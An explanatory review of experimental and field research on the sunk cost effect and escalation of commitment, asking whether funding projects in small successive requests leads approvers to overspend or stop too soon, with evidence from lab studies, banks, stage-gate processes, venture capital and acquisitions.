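The effect size d is the difference in average willingness to fund a project between people with high past spending and people with little or none, measured in standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve and half of the people with little or no past spending would fund the project, an effect of 0.44 means that about two-thirds of those with high past spending would. A shift of that size would often change the outcome in a committee that decides by a narrow majority.

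For project decisions, Roth and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies widely around the average from one setting to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 (a variance of 0.63), even after allowing for features such as the participants' age and the type of study. If the effects follow a bell curve, past spending would make no difference or reduce further investment in more than a quarter of settings, so an organisation cannot assume that its own approvers will show the average effect.

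The average may also be too high. Roth and colleagues note that many of the project studies measured a net effect, which could include influences other than sunk costs. The plane study shows how this can happen. The average could also be inflated if studies that found no effect went unpublished. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 more results averaging zero to bring the overall effect down to 0.2. That is a lot of studies, but the calculation relies on the published results being accurate, and it can't reveal whether researchers reported only their most favourable comparisons.

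Several well-known experiments found no effect. Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they paid to sail to islands and then dug for treasure. Most players decided sensibly when to leave an island, whatever the trip there had cost. Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices, and households that had paid more did not use more of it. Roth and colleagues suggest that the price was less prominent in the Zambia study than in a typical scenario, and that people could store the solution for later. The treasure game is closer to funding a project, because players had to keep paying to dig.

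Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found, according to Białek and colleagues, that the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in the usual hypothetical scenarios but a reverse effect in a task that required actual behaviour. People may think past spending ought to count when a scenario mentions it, whereas in a task that requires them to act they have to work out for themselves what matters.

People may also treat money differently from other things they invest. An earlier study suggested that people stick with a choice that required more mental effort, but a series of direct replications failed to find this (Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026). Evidence that approvers are reluctant to write off money does not show that they will stick with a proposal because they spent hours reading it.

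Even with these doubts, the evidence that past spending affects later investment is stronger than the evidence that personal responsibility does. Dozens of separate samples support the effect of past spending, and Białek's failed replication is not evidence against it, because all the participants faced the same past spending.

### What onlookers reward

Approvers usually decide with other people watching. If those people think better of someone who persists, the approver has a reason to continue that is unrelated to the project.

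*Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants. In the first, observers rated people who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy than people who did not. In the second, observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had escalated than to those who had not. In the third, which examined the decision-makers' own later conduct, those who had escalated were more trustworthy.

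The observers may therefore have interpreted the signal correctly. A person who finds it hard to abandon a failing project may also find it hard to break a promise. An employer who wants reliable managers would then have some reason to value the trait, even though it leads them to waste money on bad projects.

Umphres (2020) found a similar pattern for other qualities in four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 American adults. Observers rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. With no earlier investment, the ratings reversed, so observers were not simply rewarding determination. The pattern held with real money at stake. Umphres worked on both projects, so neither independently confirms the other, but the samples are much larger than in most of this research.

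In Kanodia and colleagues' model, managers persist to protect their reputations with employers who lack some information. In these experiments, observers rewarded persistence even though they could see that the person was escalating. Giving a board fuller information about a failing project might therefore not protect an approver who stops it, unless the board also regards stopping as a sign of good judgement.

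The ratings came from strangers who did not have to pay for the failing project. A board that will bear the loss may be less impressed by persistence, especially once it knows the final cost.

### Remedies

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation. Some were meant to weaken people's need to justify themselves, and others to improve their decisions more generally. Two apply directly to an organisation that approves money in small steps. An approver can set a minimum target in advance, such as a sales figure below which the project will get no more money. The organisation can also judge approvers on how they reached a decision instead of on how the project turned out, so that they no longer need to defend a bad result.

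The second idea did not replicate. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in the same atlas of replications that lists the tests of Staw, describes an attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021). They kept their materials and procedure as close as possible to the original but did not reproduce its effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability, and FORRT records the overall outcome as a failure. This is the only replication it lists for the 1992 study. The replication dealt with accountability, so it neither confirms nor refutes the idea of minimum targets.

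One experiment gives some indirect support for setting targets. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave people repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback on how the product was doing and others received ambiguous feedback. Later, everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback escalated. The result fits a theory that people continue because they cannot yet tell whether a project has failed, not because they are defending themselves. A target set in advance makes failure easier to recognise, so on this theory it should reduce escalation, provided the project produces something the approver can measure against the target.

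Changing the approver is the remedy that follows most directly from Staw's exercise. The students who had not made the first choice were in effect new approvers, and they gave the failing division less. But any doubt about the responsibility effect also applies to this remedy. If Białek's participants are typical, a newcomer will invest about as much as the person who started the project.

Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested the remedy in 2022. FORRT's entry on Staw lists the outcome as mixed and quotes their finding that the first of their two experiments gave no evidence of temporal stability, meaning that the effect lasts. Duration matters a great deal when requests come in series, because a newcomer who approves one request is no longer new to the project when the next one arrives.

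A new approver may also hesitate to write off a predecessor's spending, if approvers behave like the people Olivola (2018) studied. Those people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Białek and colleagues considered whether inheriting a commitment in this way could explain their own result, since it would make people who had and had not made the first choice behave alike. They rejected this explanation because both groups favoured the successful division, and people who had inherited a commitment should have favoured the failing one.

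Evidence that training in economics reduces the sunk cost effect is mixed, although the standard rule is easy to teach. Fennema and Perkins (2008) found that business students and certified accountants made better decisions about continuing a property project than psychology students did. But across all the project studies, Roth and colleagues found no significant reduction in the effect among people familiar with economic decisions. Tan and Yates (1995) found that people's background made no difference when the question was about a holiday they had already paid for, and Greitemeyer and colleagues (2005) found the effect in a similar question even among bank employees. People may know the rule without noticing that it applies to a holiday. Training has a better chance of helping with formal requests for money, which are easier to recognise as economic decisions.

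Changing the information in a request may reduce escalation more than changing who reads it. Northcraft and Neale (1986) found that people escalated less when they had information about opportunity costs, meaning what else the money could achieve. A request for $100,000 more for the billing software could state what the company would give up by paying. It could also state the expected benefit and the full remaining cost, so that the approver can compare the two, as the standard rule requires. The comparison helps only if the estimate of the remaining cost is reliable.

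### Students, imaginary money and short histories

Most participants in these experiments were students making decisions about hypothetical money. Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students who were used to making economic decisions. In project decisions, non-students showed somewhat smaller effects than students, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112). With so few experienced participants, the average of 0.44 may not apply to a finance director who reviews funding requests every week.

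It is less clear how real money changes the effect. The treasure game and Negrini's behavioural task suggest that the effect shrinks or reverses when choices have consequences. Yet in project decisions, Roth and colleagues found larger effects in surveys and field studies than in imagined scenarios. There were few such studies, and they differed from the scenarios in more than the use of real money, so the comparison cannot settle the question. Participants in either kind of study did not have a career that depended on the project, or a team that would lose its jobs if they refused.

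The spending histories in these experiments are also short. Staw's students made one investment, or read about one, and then made one more. An approver who grants ten increments has ten decisions to defend but also ten rounds of experience with the requester's estimates, and an experiment with a single later decision cannot show which matters more. Roth and colleagues found that past spending influenced project decisions more when the scenario placed a long time between the first investment and the next. But they often had to judge the delay from phrases such as "several weeks later", and the participants had usually waited only moments.

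Staw and Fox (1977) recorded three consecutive investment decisions after a project had begun to fail. Later researchers interpreted the results differently. McCain (1986) reports that escalation disappeared after one additional allocation, measuring it by comparing people who had made the first choice with people who had not. Roth and colleagues report that participants invested significantly more at the third decision than at the second. These findings can both be true, because if everyone invested more at the third decision, spending would rise again without a renewed difference between those who had chosen the project and those who had not.

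## Experiments on small requests made one after another

An approver who has already spent $5 million on a project may be more willing to keep spending, but that doesn't mean they would approve five $1 million requests more readily than one $5 million request.

Garland (1990), in *Throwing Good Money After Bad*, varied both the amount already spent and the size of the request. He gave 407 students a version of Arkes and Blumer's plane scenario in which the company had spent between 10% and 90% of a $10 million budget. One group rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they were to authorise the next $1 million. Another rated how likely they were to authorise the rest of the budget, which ranged from $9 million down to $1 million.

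Students' willingness to spend more rose linearly with the share already spent. The size of the request made almost no difference. Willingness averaged 52.00 among students asked about the next $1 million and 51.95 among those asked about all the remaining money. If small requests were easier to grant, the students deciding on only $1 million should have been much more willing.

Splitting a request into smaller ones may make a requester less likely to get the full sum. Suppose a project needs another $9 million and people approve requests as often as Garland's averages imply. A single request for the full amount would succeed 52% of the time. If it were split into nine requests for $1 million, each with a 52% chance independent of the others, all nine would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Each would need a 93% chance to match the single request. Splitting therefore helps a requester get the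 whole sum only if each approval makes the next nearly certain, though a requester turned down at the sixth request would still have received $5 million.

Garland's students each answered only one of the two questions, either the one about the next million or the one about all the remaining money. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) asked the same people both questions and found a large gap between the answers. The average answer in their first experiment was 65.37 for the next million and 49.25 for all the remaining money. In their second experiment, the averages were 49.35 and 35.47.

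Some of that gap arises because people who see both questions try to be consistent. Anyone willing to grant all the remaining money must also be willing to grant the next million, so rating the larger request higher would be inconsistent. Preferring the smaller request can also be sensible, because it leaves the approver free to stop later. Most approvers, like Garland's students, see only one request and have nothing to compare it with. A finance director who knows that the alternative was to fund everything at once is more like the people who answered both questions.

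Wording may also matter. For participants whose company had spent $9 million of its $10 million, "the next million" and "all the money remaining" were the same $1 million, yet their answers averaged 65.40 for the first description and 60.14 for the second. Conlon and Garland did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. If it is real, it must come from the wording or the order of the questions.

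### Past spending or nearness to completion

Garland's scenario has the same weakness as the original plane study, because a company that had spent 90% of its budget had also finished 90% of the work. Conlon and Garland told 582 business students about a company developing a sonar-scrambling material for submarines, and independently varied the amount spent and the share of the work completed. The averages below show how likely the students were to authorise the next $1 million.

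| Already spent | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 56.97 | 59.84 | 66.11 |
| $5 million | 58.16 | 70.62 | 76.00 |
| $9 million | 60.69 | 59.82 | 74.57 |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where spending and completion match, willingness rises from 57 to 71 to 75, much as it did in Garland's experiment. But among students who read that the project was 10% complete, willingness barely changes as spending rises from $1 million to $9 million. Across the whole experiment, completion had a clear effect (p < 0.001) and spending did not (p < 0.19).

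The students who had spent more also had less left in the budget, so Conlon and Garland ran a second experiment with 226 students. Some read that the company had spent $1 million of a $10 million budget, and others that it had spent $9 million of an $18 million budget, so both groups had $9 million left. Students with a project 90% complete averaged 58.42, against 39.53 for those with a project 10% complete. The amount spent again made no difference, and neither did having made the first investment personally. However, Conlon and Garland doubt that a scenario with so little detail made anyone feel responsible.

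In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) also found the completion effect among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They found no sign of the usual sunk cost effect in any of these groups.

The students may not have been biased. They knew neither the remaining cost nor the profit, so they may have used how close the project was to completion as a guide to both. Conlon and Garland suspect a less sensible reason, that finishing gradually replaces making money as the goal. They trace the idea to Brockner, Shaw and Rubin, who argued in 1979 that people begin investing for economic reasons and continue for other reasons.

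The students did not work out the remaining cost carefully. At the same rate of spending, a project whose first 10% cost $1 million would need another $9 million, while one whose first 10% cost $9 million would need another $81 million. An approver should be much less willing to continue with the expensive project, yet students in the second experiment averaged 40.36 for the cheap one and 38.73 for the expensive one. They may have ignored what the spending implied about future costs. Or they may have noticed it and become warier, while a bias towards past spending roughly cancelled this out. Conlon and Garland's results are therefore strong evidence that completion matters, but they give weaker support to the claim that past spending has no effect.

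Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, studied how nearness to a goal affects people. With progress held constant, higher sunk costs made participants less likely to persist. In another experiment, participants valued the goal more the closer they were to it. In further tests, people committed to one course of action also valued the alternatives less. An approver affected in this way would misjudge both sides of the standard rule, overestimating the benefit and undervaluing other uses of the money.

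How close a project is to completion may also affect what the approver is told. *The Consequences of Completion* (2011) reports three studies, one of groups and two of individuals, that link high completion to further investment and to a willingness to conceal bad news. If requesters behave this way, approvers will have the least reliable information about a project when they are most inclined to fund it.

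The requester usually supplies the completion figure as well. In Conlon and Garland's scenario, it came from the engineering department. At the hospital, the project team had spent $40,000 after the first payment. It could have called the work 50% complete, using its original estimate of $80,000, or 35% complete, using its revised estimate of $115,000. The true figure was 20%. Baucells, Grushka-Cockayne and Hwang (2024) model a project leader who clings to the initial plan and dislikes losses, and they find that the choice of progress measure affects whether the leader abandons the project. The usual measures are the money spent, the work planned by a given date, and the budgeted value of the work done. Only the last shows how complete the work is, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the budget.

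### Budgets that stop people too soon

The most important contrary result concerns people who give up too early. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, Heath (1995) proposed that people track their spending against a mental budget and stop once it runs out, even if spending a little more would bring a large return.

Heath tested this with students who made repeated investment decisions for real money. According to Ting's summary, participants withdrew more often when they could see what the investment would pay, apparently because they treated the payoff as their budget. They became more willing to quit as their spending approached that amount. Higher sunk costs led to escalation only when Heath didn't state the payoff, and participants then seemed to assume that a bigger investment would earn a bigger return.

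The formula for the biased approver compares 100 + λS with the remaining cost R. Someone who subtracts all past spending from the benefit has a λ of -1 and continues only if the total cost, including past spending, is no more than the benefit. This test is correct only before a project starts.

Splitting a request can increase the loss when a board abandons a project worth finishing. The construction firm has spent $1 million on an office block, needs $500,000 to finish it, and expects to sell it for $1.2 million. A board with a mental budget of $1.2 million would refuse a single request for $500,000, because total spending would reach $1.5 million. It would lose the $1 million already spent, whereas finishing would have limited the loss to $300,000. If the firm instead makes five requests for $100,000, the board grants two, reaches its limit and refuses the third. It then loses $1.2 million,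 even though another $300,000 would have finished a building worth $1.2 million.

A mental budget works better for the hospital, where the estimates are too low. A limit of $100,000 allows the first two payments of $40,000 and blocks the third, which is when the hospital should stop anyway. The rule is crude, but it depends only on the amount already spent, which the hospital knows, and not on the team's estimate of the remaining cost. An organisation whose requesters habitually underestimate might reasonably accept the rule even though it would cancel a few projects like the office block.

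Professional training makes early stopping less likely. *Mental budgeting versus marginal decision making* (Fennema and Perkins, 2008) compared accountants and business students with psychology students on problems like Heath's. The accountants and business students made better decisions, which included continuing when future benefits exceeded future costs. Performance was also correlated with training in managerial accounting. However, *Looking to the Past or to the Future*, an undated working paper on reviews of capital projects, found that managers were less likely to continue when a review emphasised that returns had fallen short of the original projections, even though continuing would have produced a positive return overall. Organisations that pay in increments hold many such reviews, and a review that compares results with the plan may lead an approver to drop a project that is still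 worth finishing.

Heath expected escalation where people cannot easily track what they have spent, and *Mnemonomics* gives this some support. In that paper, Baliga and Ely propose that sunk costs make up for poor memory. They distinguish a "Concorde effect", in which high sunk costs make an investor more eager to finish, from a "pro-rata effect", in which they make the investor less eager. Participants in the basic version of their experiment showed the pro-rata effect, but the pattern reversed when the experimenters restricted what participants could remember.

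Time and effort are harder to fit into Heath's account. Both are difficult to add up, so the account predicts that people will escalate them freely. Cunha and Caldieraro, in *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, describe an opposing explanation, in which people who cannot enter an investment in a mental account feel no need to recover it and so show no sunk cost effect. Cunha and Caldieraro argue that effort can still produce the effect because people want to justify having made it, but failed replications by Bogdanov and colleagues count against this argument. Heath's prediction is therefore safer to apply to untallied spending, as when a finance director signs a fourth request for $100,000 without seeing the first three, than to untallied hours.

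### Paying by the tick

In the 1970s psychologists began to study what they called entrapment, using games in which costs mount in small steps while a person waits for a prize. In *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) had people watch a counter and pay a small amount for each tick. They could quit at any time, but they might win cash if the counter reached a number that a computer had generated, which could happen on the next tick.

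These games resemble a series of small requests more closely than a scenario with a single decision does. They also let an experimenter change what happens when the player does nothing. Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979) compared people whose spending continued unless they chose to quit with people whose spending stopped unless they chose to go on. Those who had to choose to continue spent less.

That result favours approval in small steps, because a project with a single approval keeps spending until somebody intervenes, whereas one that has to ask for each payment stops unless the approver agrees. The benefit disappears if an organisation lets unanswered requests go through, or renews a budget each quarter unless someone objects. Attocode's coding agent has the safer default, since it treats a minute's silence as a refusal. It is less clear whether the benefit lasts over many requests. A person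 who presses the same key to approve a thirtieth request is making an active choice only in a formal sense, and the entrapment games do not test approvers who have dozens of other requests to answer.

The best-known entrapment game is the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. The two highest bidders both pay what they bid, but only the highest wins a dollar. Allan Teger wrote a 1980 book about the game, reissued in 2013 as *Too Much Invested to Quit*. Ting cites Teger's finding that people often end up bidding more than a dollar.

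Suppose you have bid 95 cents and a rival bids $1. If you quit, you lose 95 cents. If you bid $1.05 and the rival quits, you lose only 5 cents. If the rival bids again and you quit, you lose $1.05. Raising your bid could save you 90 cents or cost you another 10, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will quit is above 10%. A player who ignores sunk costs can therefore keep bidding well past a dollar for as long as the rival seems close to quitting. The auction shows how a series of defensible steps can produce an absurd total, as the hospital's payments did. But it is poor evidence of a bias towards past spending, and most funding decisions lack the rivalry that drives it.

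Experiments have found less escalation in games without a rival. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Friedman and colleagues tried nine variations of their treasure game meant to encourage or discourage the fallacy, including whether players saw an island's value on arrival or had to discover it. The effect stayed small and erratic, and the changes mostly did not affect it.

Ting noticed that studies in which people make a series of investments tend to find that high sunk costs lead to withdrawal, while scenarios with one decision tend to find the opposite. The likely reason is that someone who pays several times sees what each payment achieved and can revise their expectations, whereas someone reading a scenario has only the history the experimenter wrote. For example, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers found withdrawal in oil exploration, and Conlon and Garland point out that each dry well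 was a strong sign of poor returns to come. Few projects provide such clear evidence, so someone approving software or research may learn much less from each increment than these participants did.

### Small favours before large ones

Salespeople and charities have long believed that someone who agrees to a small request will find it harder to refuse a bigger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, after the door-to-door seller who only has to get one foot inside. Freedman and Fraser tested it in two experiments, reported in *Compliance without Pressure* (1966).

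In the first experiment, a caller phoned women at home and asked a few questions about the soap they used. A few days later the caller asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through the cupboards to list every household product. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. The second experiment asked residents to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Of those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign on the same subject, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of those nobody had approached before. Different people made the two requests, so the residents were not just being consistent with someone they had already met.

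Later experiments found a much weaker effect. Dillard and colleagues pooled them in a 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a small first request and agreeing to the larger one, even under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked agree, that correlation means about 58% agree after a small first request and about 42% without one. The effect also requires a prosocial topic, such as road safety or a charity.

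The usual explanation is self-perception: people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful, and then act accordingly. If so, a more demanding first favour should have a stronger effect, because it is stronger evidence that the person is helpful, but Dillard and colleagues found no such relationship. They found that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, but not on the delay between the two requests.

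Budget approvals differ from these experiments in ways that should weaken the effect further. A finance director who releases $100,000 for billing software is spending the company's money on something it expects to profit from, not doing a good deed. The first payment also buys information about the project, unlike agreeing to put a small sign in the garden. When the increments are equal, the later requests are no larger than the first. The closest match is a cheap trial followed by a request for the full system, especially for a cause people feel good about supporting. Having agreed to a small trial might make it harder for a manager to refuse the full programme if the trial was of equipment for disabled staff than if it was of new billing software.

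Dillard and colleagues also examined the reverse tactic of asking for something large, being refused and then asking for less. Its effect was about as small, with a correlation of 0.15, and it worked only when the smaller request followed quickly. A project team that asks for $1 million, is refused, and comes back the same afternoon asking for $100,000 might gain a little. But it would also have told the director the full price, which a team that starts by asking for $100,000 doesn't have to do.

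### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared approvers who received a single request for a sum of money with approvers who received requests for the same sum in successive parts. Garland's came closest, but each of his students made only one decision, either about the next $1 million or about everything left in the budget. The effect of splitting a request on total spending is therefore still inferred from experiments designed to test something else.

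A direct test could use the company's billing software. Half of the participants would decide once whether to spend $1 million, and the other half would decide up to ten times whether to spend $100,000. Both groups would get the same news about the project at the same points. The software would be worth finishing in some versions of the experiment but not in others. Comparing the groups across these versions would show whether people who pay in parts spend too much, stop too soon, or make better use of the news.

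When approvers stop would probably depend on what each request shows. Heath's results suggest that they would stop early if they saw the running total beside the expected benefit, but continue longer if they saw only the next $100,000. Counting silence as approval should also lead to more spending than counting it as refusal. The size of each request seems less important, at least if the approver never sees an alternative size.

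Completion is the hardest of these influences to remove, because splitting the funding automatically introduces it. An approver who funds the whole project at the start may decide only once, when the software is 0% complete, but one who pays in ten parts decides on the last part when the software is supposedly 90% complete. People in Conlon and Garland's experiments were most willing to pay at that stage. Paying then is usually right if the team's progress reports are accurate, but if they are too optimistic, the approver may be asked for a supposedly final payment several times.

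## Records of lenders, investors and firms that fund in rounds

Loan officers, venture capitalists and chief executives make decisions about real money, and many of them decide repeatedly about the same borrower or company. Their records cover experienced approvers over many years, which laboratory studies can't do. But nobody assigns bad loans to bankers at random, so a pattern in the records may have causes other than reluctance to write off past spending.

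*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the sunk cost fallacy is probably not the main reason large organisations keep funding failing projects, and attributes the behaviour to non-psychological causes such as competition. One of its examples is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built. The British government privately thought the plane a commercial disaster and almost cancelled it, but political and legal problems kept both countries from pulling out. According to the essay, coalitions of politicians and officials found it in their own interest to continue at every point. If so, teaching them about sunk costs would have achieved little, since they already knew the project would lose money.

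Sceptics can also attribute escalation to career incentives, as in Kanodia and colleagues' model of managers with reputations to protect, and to private information. For example, a banker who keeps lending to a struggling shop may know that the owner is about to sell a house. Evidence against the sceptics has to show escalation that these causes cannot explain.

### Bad loans and new bankers

When a borrower falls behind, a bank usually makes a provision, a charge in its accounts for an expected loss, and later writes off what it no longer hopes to recover. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, reasoned that executives who feel responsible for a loan will delay both steps, so banks should recognise more losses after senior managers leave. In nine years of data from 132 California banks, executive turnover predicted higher provisions and write-offs.

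Staw and colleagues found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the explanation that executives lost their jobs because of bad loans. But a board may hear about bad loans before they reach the accounts and bring in new executives to deal with them. New executives also have a selfish reason to recognize losses quickly, because people will blame their predecessors for losses in the first year, and later years will look better by comparison. A write-off shows that the bank has admitted a loss, but not whether the old executives had kept lending to the borrower.

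Evidence from another bank supports the sceptics. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a commercial bank that routinely moved its loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected a move, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about whether the borrower would repay. This was probably because they knew a successor would soon discover anything they left out. A new officer's judgment can't explain the change, because the successor had not yet arrived. Some officers who seem not to recognise a bad loan may therefore be choosing not to report it.

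Rotating loan officers can also do harm. *Costs of Job Rotation* explains that if nobody can verify what an officer knows about a borrower, the bank cannot tell whether the officer or the successor is to blame for a bad result, and officers make less effort. This problem is more likely with a loan to a family restaurant, which may depend on the officer's opinion of the owner, than with a mortgage on a surveyed house.

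Closer monitoring is an alternative to changing the decision-maker. In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) examined commercial lending decisions under a policy meant to curb escalation. They found less escalation when the bank monitored its lenders more closely or changed the decision-maker. However, some lenders resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings. A riskier rating brings closer monitoring, so a lender who wants to avoid that has a reason to keep the old rating.

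This kind of evasion can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose 100 loans go bad, and lenders escalate on half of them without monitoring but on only a fifth with it. If lenders avoid monitoring on 40 loans by leaving their ratings unchanged, they will escalate on 20 of those and on 12 of the 60 that are monitored. The total falls from 50 to 32, a cut of 18 percentage points. But an auditor who checks only the monitored loans will find a rate of 20% and credit the policy with a cut of 30 points. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* draws a similar lesson from the bank's experience, though it adds that the overall results still seem to have been an improvement.

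The ratings also make the benefit harder to measure, because borrowers under closer monitoring are riskier than the rest and a sensible lender would cut back on them anyway.

### Gates inside companies

Many companies fund new products through a series of gates, meetings at which a manager decides whether a project may continue to its next stage. A finance director who is asked to fund billing software in ten separate requests is in much the same position. *Escalation of commitment in NPD and cost saving IT projects* (2019) uses records of 820 projects over four and a half years. In some cases the same manager decided at two consecutive gates, and in others a different manager took over for the second. Projects were more likely to pass the second gate if the same manager had approved them at the first.

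The paper recommends that companies never let one manager decide two gates in a row. But managers who approved a project may have liked it more from the start than the newcomers did, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued about Staw's students, so the result does not prove that approving a project makes managers more committed to it. The higher approval rate also does not show that the extra approvals were mistakes, because that depends on each project's benefit and remaining cost.

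In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon also tested separating first decisions from later ones in a working organisation, and found conditional support for it.

In the data on 820 projects, large investments were more likely than small ones to gain further approval after the first. This does not support the idea that small sums are approved more easily. But the reason may only be that managers examine large projects more closely at the first review, so fewer weak ones pass.

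*Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the former handset maker Sony Ericsson, describes problems that changing the manager would not solve. Early in a project, so much was uncertain that people found it hard to prove a business case wrong. Better evidence came later, but by then they were focused on finishing and were less inclined to update the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely, perhaps because managers who hear about a problem would rather fix it than give up. A second company's data showed the same three patterns.

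The hospital would have saved the most by refusing one of its first two requests. If Sony Ericsson's experience is typical, approvers have the least evidence for refusing those early requests.

### Later rounds of venture capital

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, which typically raise money in several rounds. In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) analysed American firms' investments between 1989 and 2004. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end the investment, even though expected returns fell from round to round.

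A falling termination rate does not by itself show escalation. Suppose a firm funds 100 companies, half of them hopeless, and at each round spots and drops 40% of the hopeless ones that remain. It drops 20 of the 100, then 12 of the remaining 80, then about 7 of the remaining 68. The rate falls from 20% to 15% to about 11%, although the firm is equally strict with hopeless companies in every round.

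The declining returns make Guler's result harder to dismiss, because the surviving companies in this example get better on average. But later investors often pay more per share for a company that has proved itself, so the return on new money can fall while the company improves. A lower return may also be acceptable if the company is less likely to fail. A firm is escalating only if it could have earned more elsewhere at the same risk.

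Guler suggests that politics inside the firm influences these decisions, as does pressure from co-investors and from limited partners, the outside investors who supply most of a fund's money. A partner who votes to drop a colleague's company may need that colleague's vote next month, and a firm that leaves its co-investors to pay for a round alone may not hear about their next deal. The sceptics have incentives like these in mind. Guler also warns that safeguards against individual bias can create such pressures. An investment committee, for example, might correct one partner's attachment to a company but also let the partners trade votes.

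McGrath, who had defended a broad use of real options against Adner and Levinthal, found the study sobering. She had advised companies to be ruthless in closing uncertain projects that missed their goals. She wrote that if investment professionals found this so hard, one might expect ordinary companies to be far worse at it.

Failing investments are hard to stop partly because failure is hard to recognise. Guler (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, found that a firm's experience in the industry and its distance from the company helped explain how it handled unsuccessful investments, but not successful ones. She infers that bad news is more ambiguous than good news, which any investor can read easily. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger also linked ambiguous feedback to escalation in an experiment, so some investors may stop late because they are genuinely unsure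 whether an investment is failing.

New investors have no earlier spending to recover, so they offer a check on existing ones. Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Inside Rounds and VC Returns*, found that rounds funded only by existing investors were followed by more failures, fewer stock-market flotations and lower returns on the cash invested. Some of this is to be expected, since existing investors often fund a round alone because outsiders have declined, and these companies are weaker to begin with.

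That explains the failures better than it explains the low returns, since an investor who pays a low enough price can earn a normal return even on weak companies. The existing investors may therefore be paying too much. Overpaying costs them less than it would cost an outsider, because they already own many of the old shares and a high price for new shares protects the value of the old ones.

Repeated funding by the same investor can also be a sign of success. ION Analytics, a financial news service, reports that Coatue, an existing investor, led a 2026 round valuing the software company Databricks at $188 billion, 40% more than in February. A banker told the service that existing shareholders use such rounds to preserve their ownership and their oversight of the board.

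### Acquisitions whose price changed after signing

Most field evidence on sunk costs is hard to interpret because people who have paid more for something usually also wanted it more, as Guenzel (2025) points out in *In Too Deep*. Basketball teams stay committed to players they picked early in the draft, and mutual fund managers close losing positions more readily if they inherited them. Both patterns could arise because people were too optimistic at the start and learned slowly. Companies are also more likely to sell a business once the CEO who bought it has left, but the new CEO may have different information, or the board may have wanted a new strategy.

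Guenzel's solution was to find buyers whose costs changed after they had committed. Suppose a company agrees to buy a business for one million of its own shares, worth $100 each at signing. Such deals take an average of 105 days to complete. If a stock market rise lifts the shares to $108 before completion, the business costs $108 million instead of $100 million, although the buyer's opinion of it at signing was the same. Guenzel counted only the part of each price change that came from unexpected movements in the overall market, and compared deals from the same year.

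In the model behind the test, a biased manager sells the business only if

X < −κC,

where C is the price paid and X is what the company gains by keeping the business instead of selling it. The weight κ (kappa) does the same job as λ in the formula for the biased approver. With κ = 0, the manager sells as soon as keeping the business means a loss. With κ = 0.1, a manager who paid $100 million will accept a loss of up to $10 million before selling, and one who paid $108 million will accept up to $10.8 million.

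The main sample consists of 279 businesses that American public companies bought and later sold in full, plus similar ones they did not sell. The median price was $99 million. Guenzel estimated how much the rate of sale falls when the accidental cost increase moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a difference of about 1.3% of the buyer's stock-market value.

| Comparison | Fall in the rate of sale |
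|---|---|
| Main sample | 8–9% |
| Only businesses that the buyer eventually sold | 8% |
| CEO who bought the business still in office | 13% |
| New CEO in office | 7%, at the edge of statistical significance |
| Buyers not short of funds | 13% |
| Buyers short of funds | 6% |
| Market movements after the deal was complete | None detected |
| Deals with a fixed price in dollars | None detected |

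An 8% fall means that about 92 businesses were sold in a given period where 100 would have been otherwise. Financial distress in the acquired business's industry raised the rate of sale by nearly 50%, so current conditions influenced executives far more than chance variation in the price did. Under the standard rule, though, that variation should not have influenced them at all.

The last two rows of the table are checks on whether rising markets discourage sales for some other reason. If they did, the effect should also appear for market movements just after completion, or in deals where the number of shares adjusts to keep the dollar price constant. Companies withdraw from only about 10% of stock deals, and very seldom after the market has risen, which counts against the possibility that a rising price drives away half-hearted buyers and leaves only enthusiasts.

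The sceptics' explanations fit these results poorly. Private information at signing cannot account for a price change that came afterwards, and there is no clear reason why competition would depend on that change. Career incentives are harder to rule out, because a CEO may fear how directors will view a loss, and a business sold for $80 million shows a bigger loss if it was bought for $108 million than if it was bought for $100 million. Younger CEOs, who have more of their careers ahead of them, did not show a stronger effect, though age is a rough measure of such fears. If directors do blame a CEO for chance movements in the stock market, there is still a bias, but it is the directors' bias.

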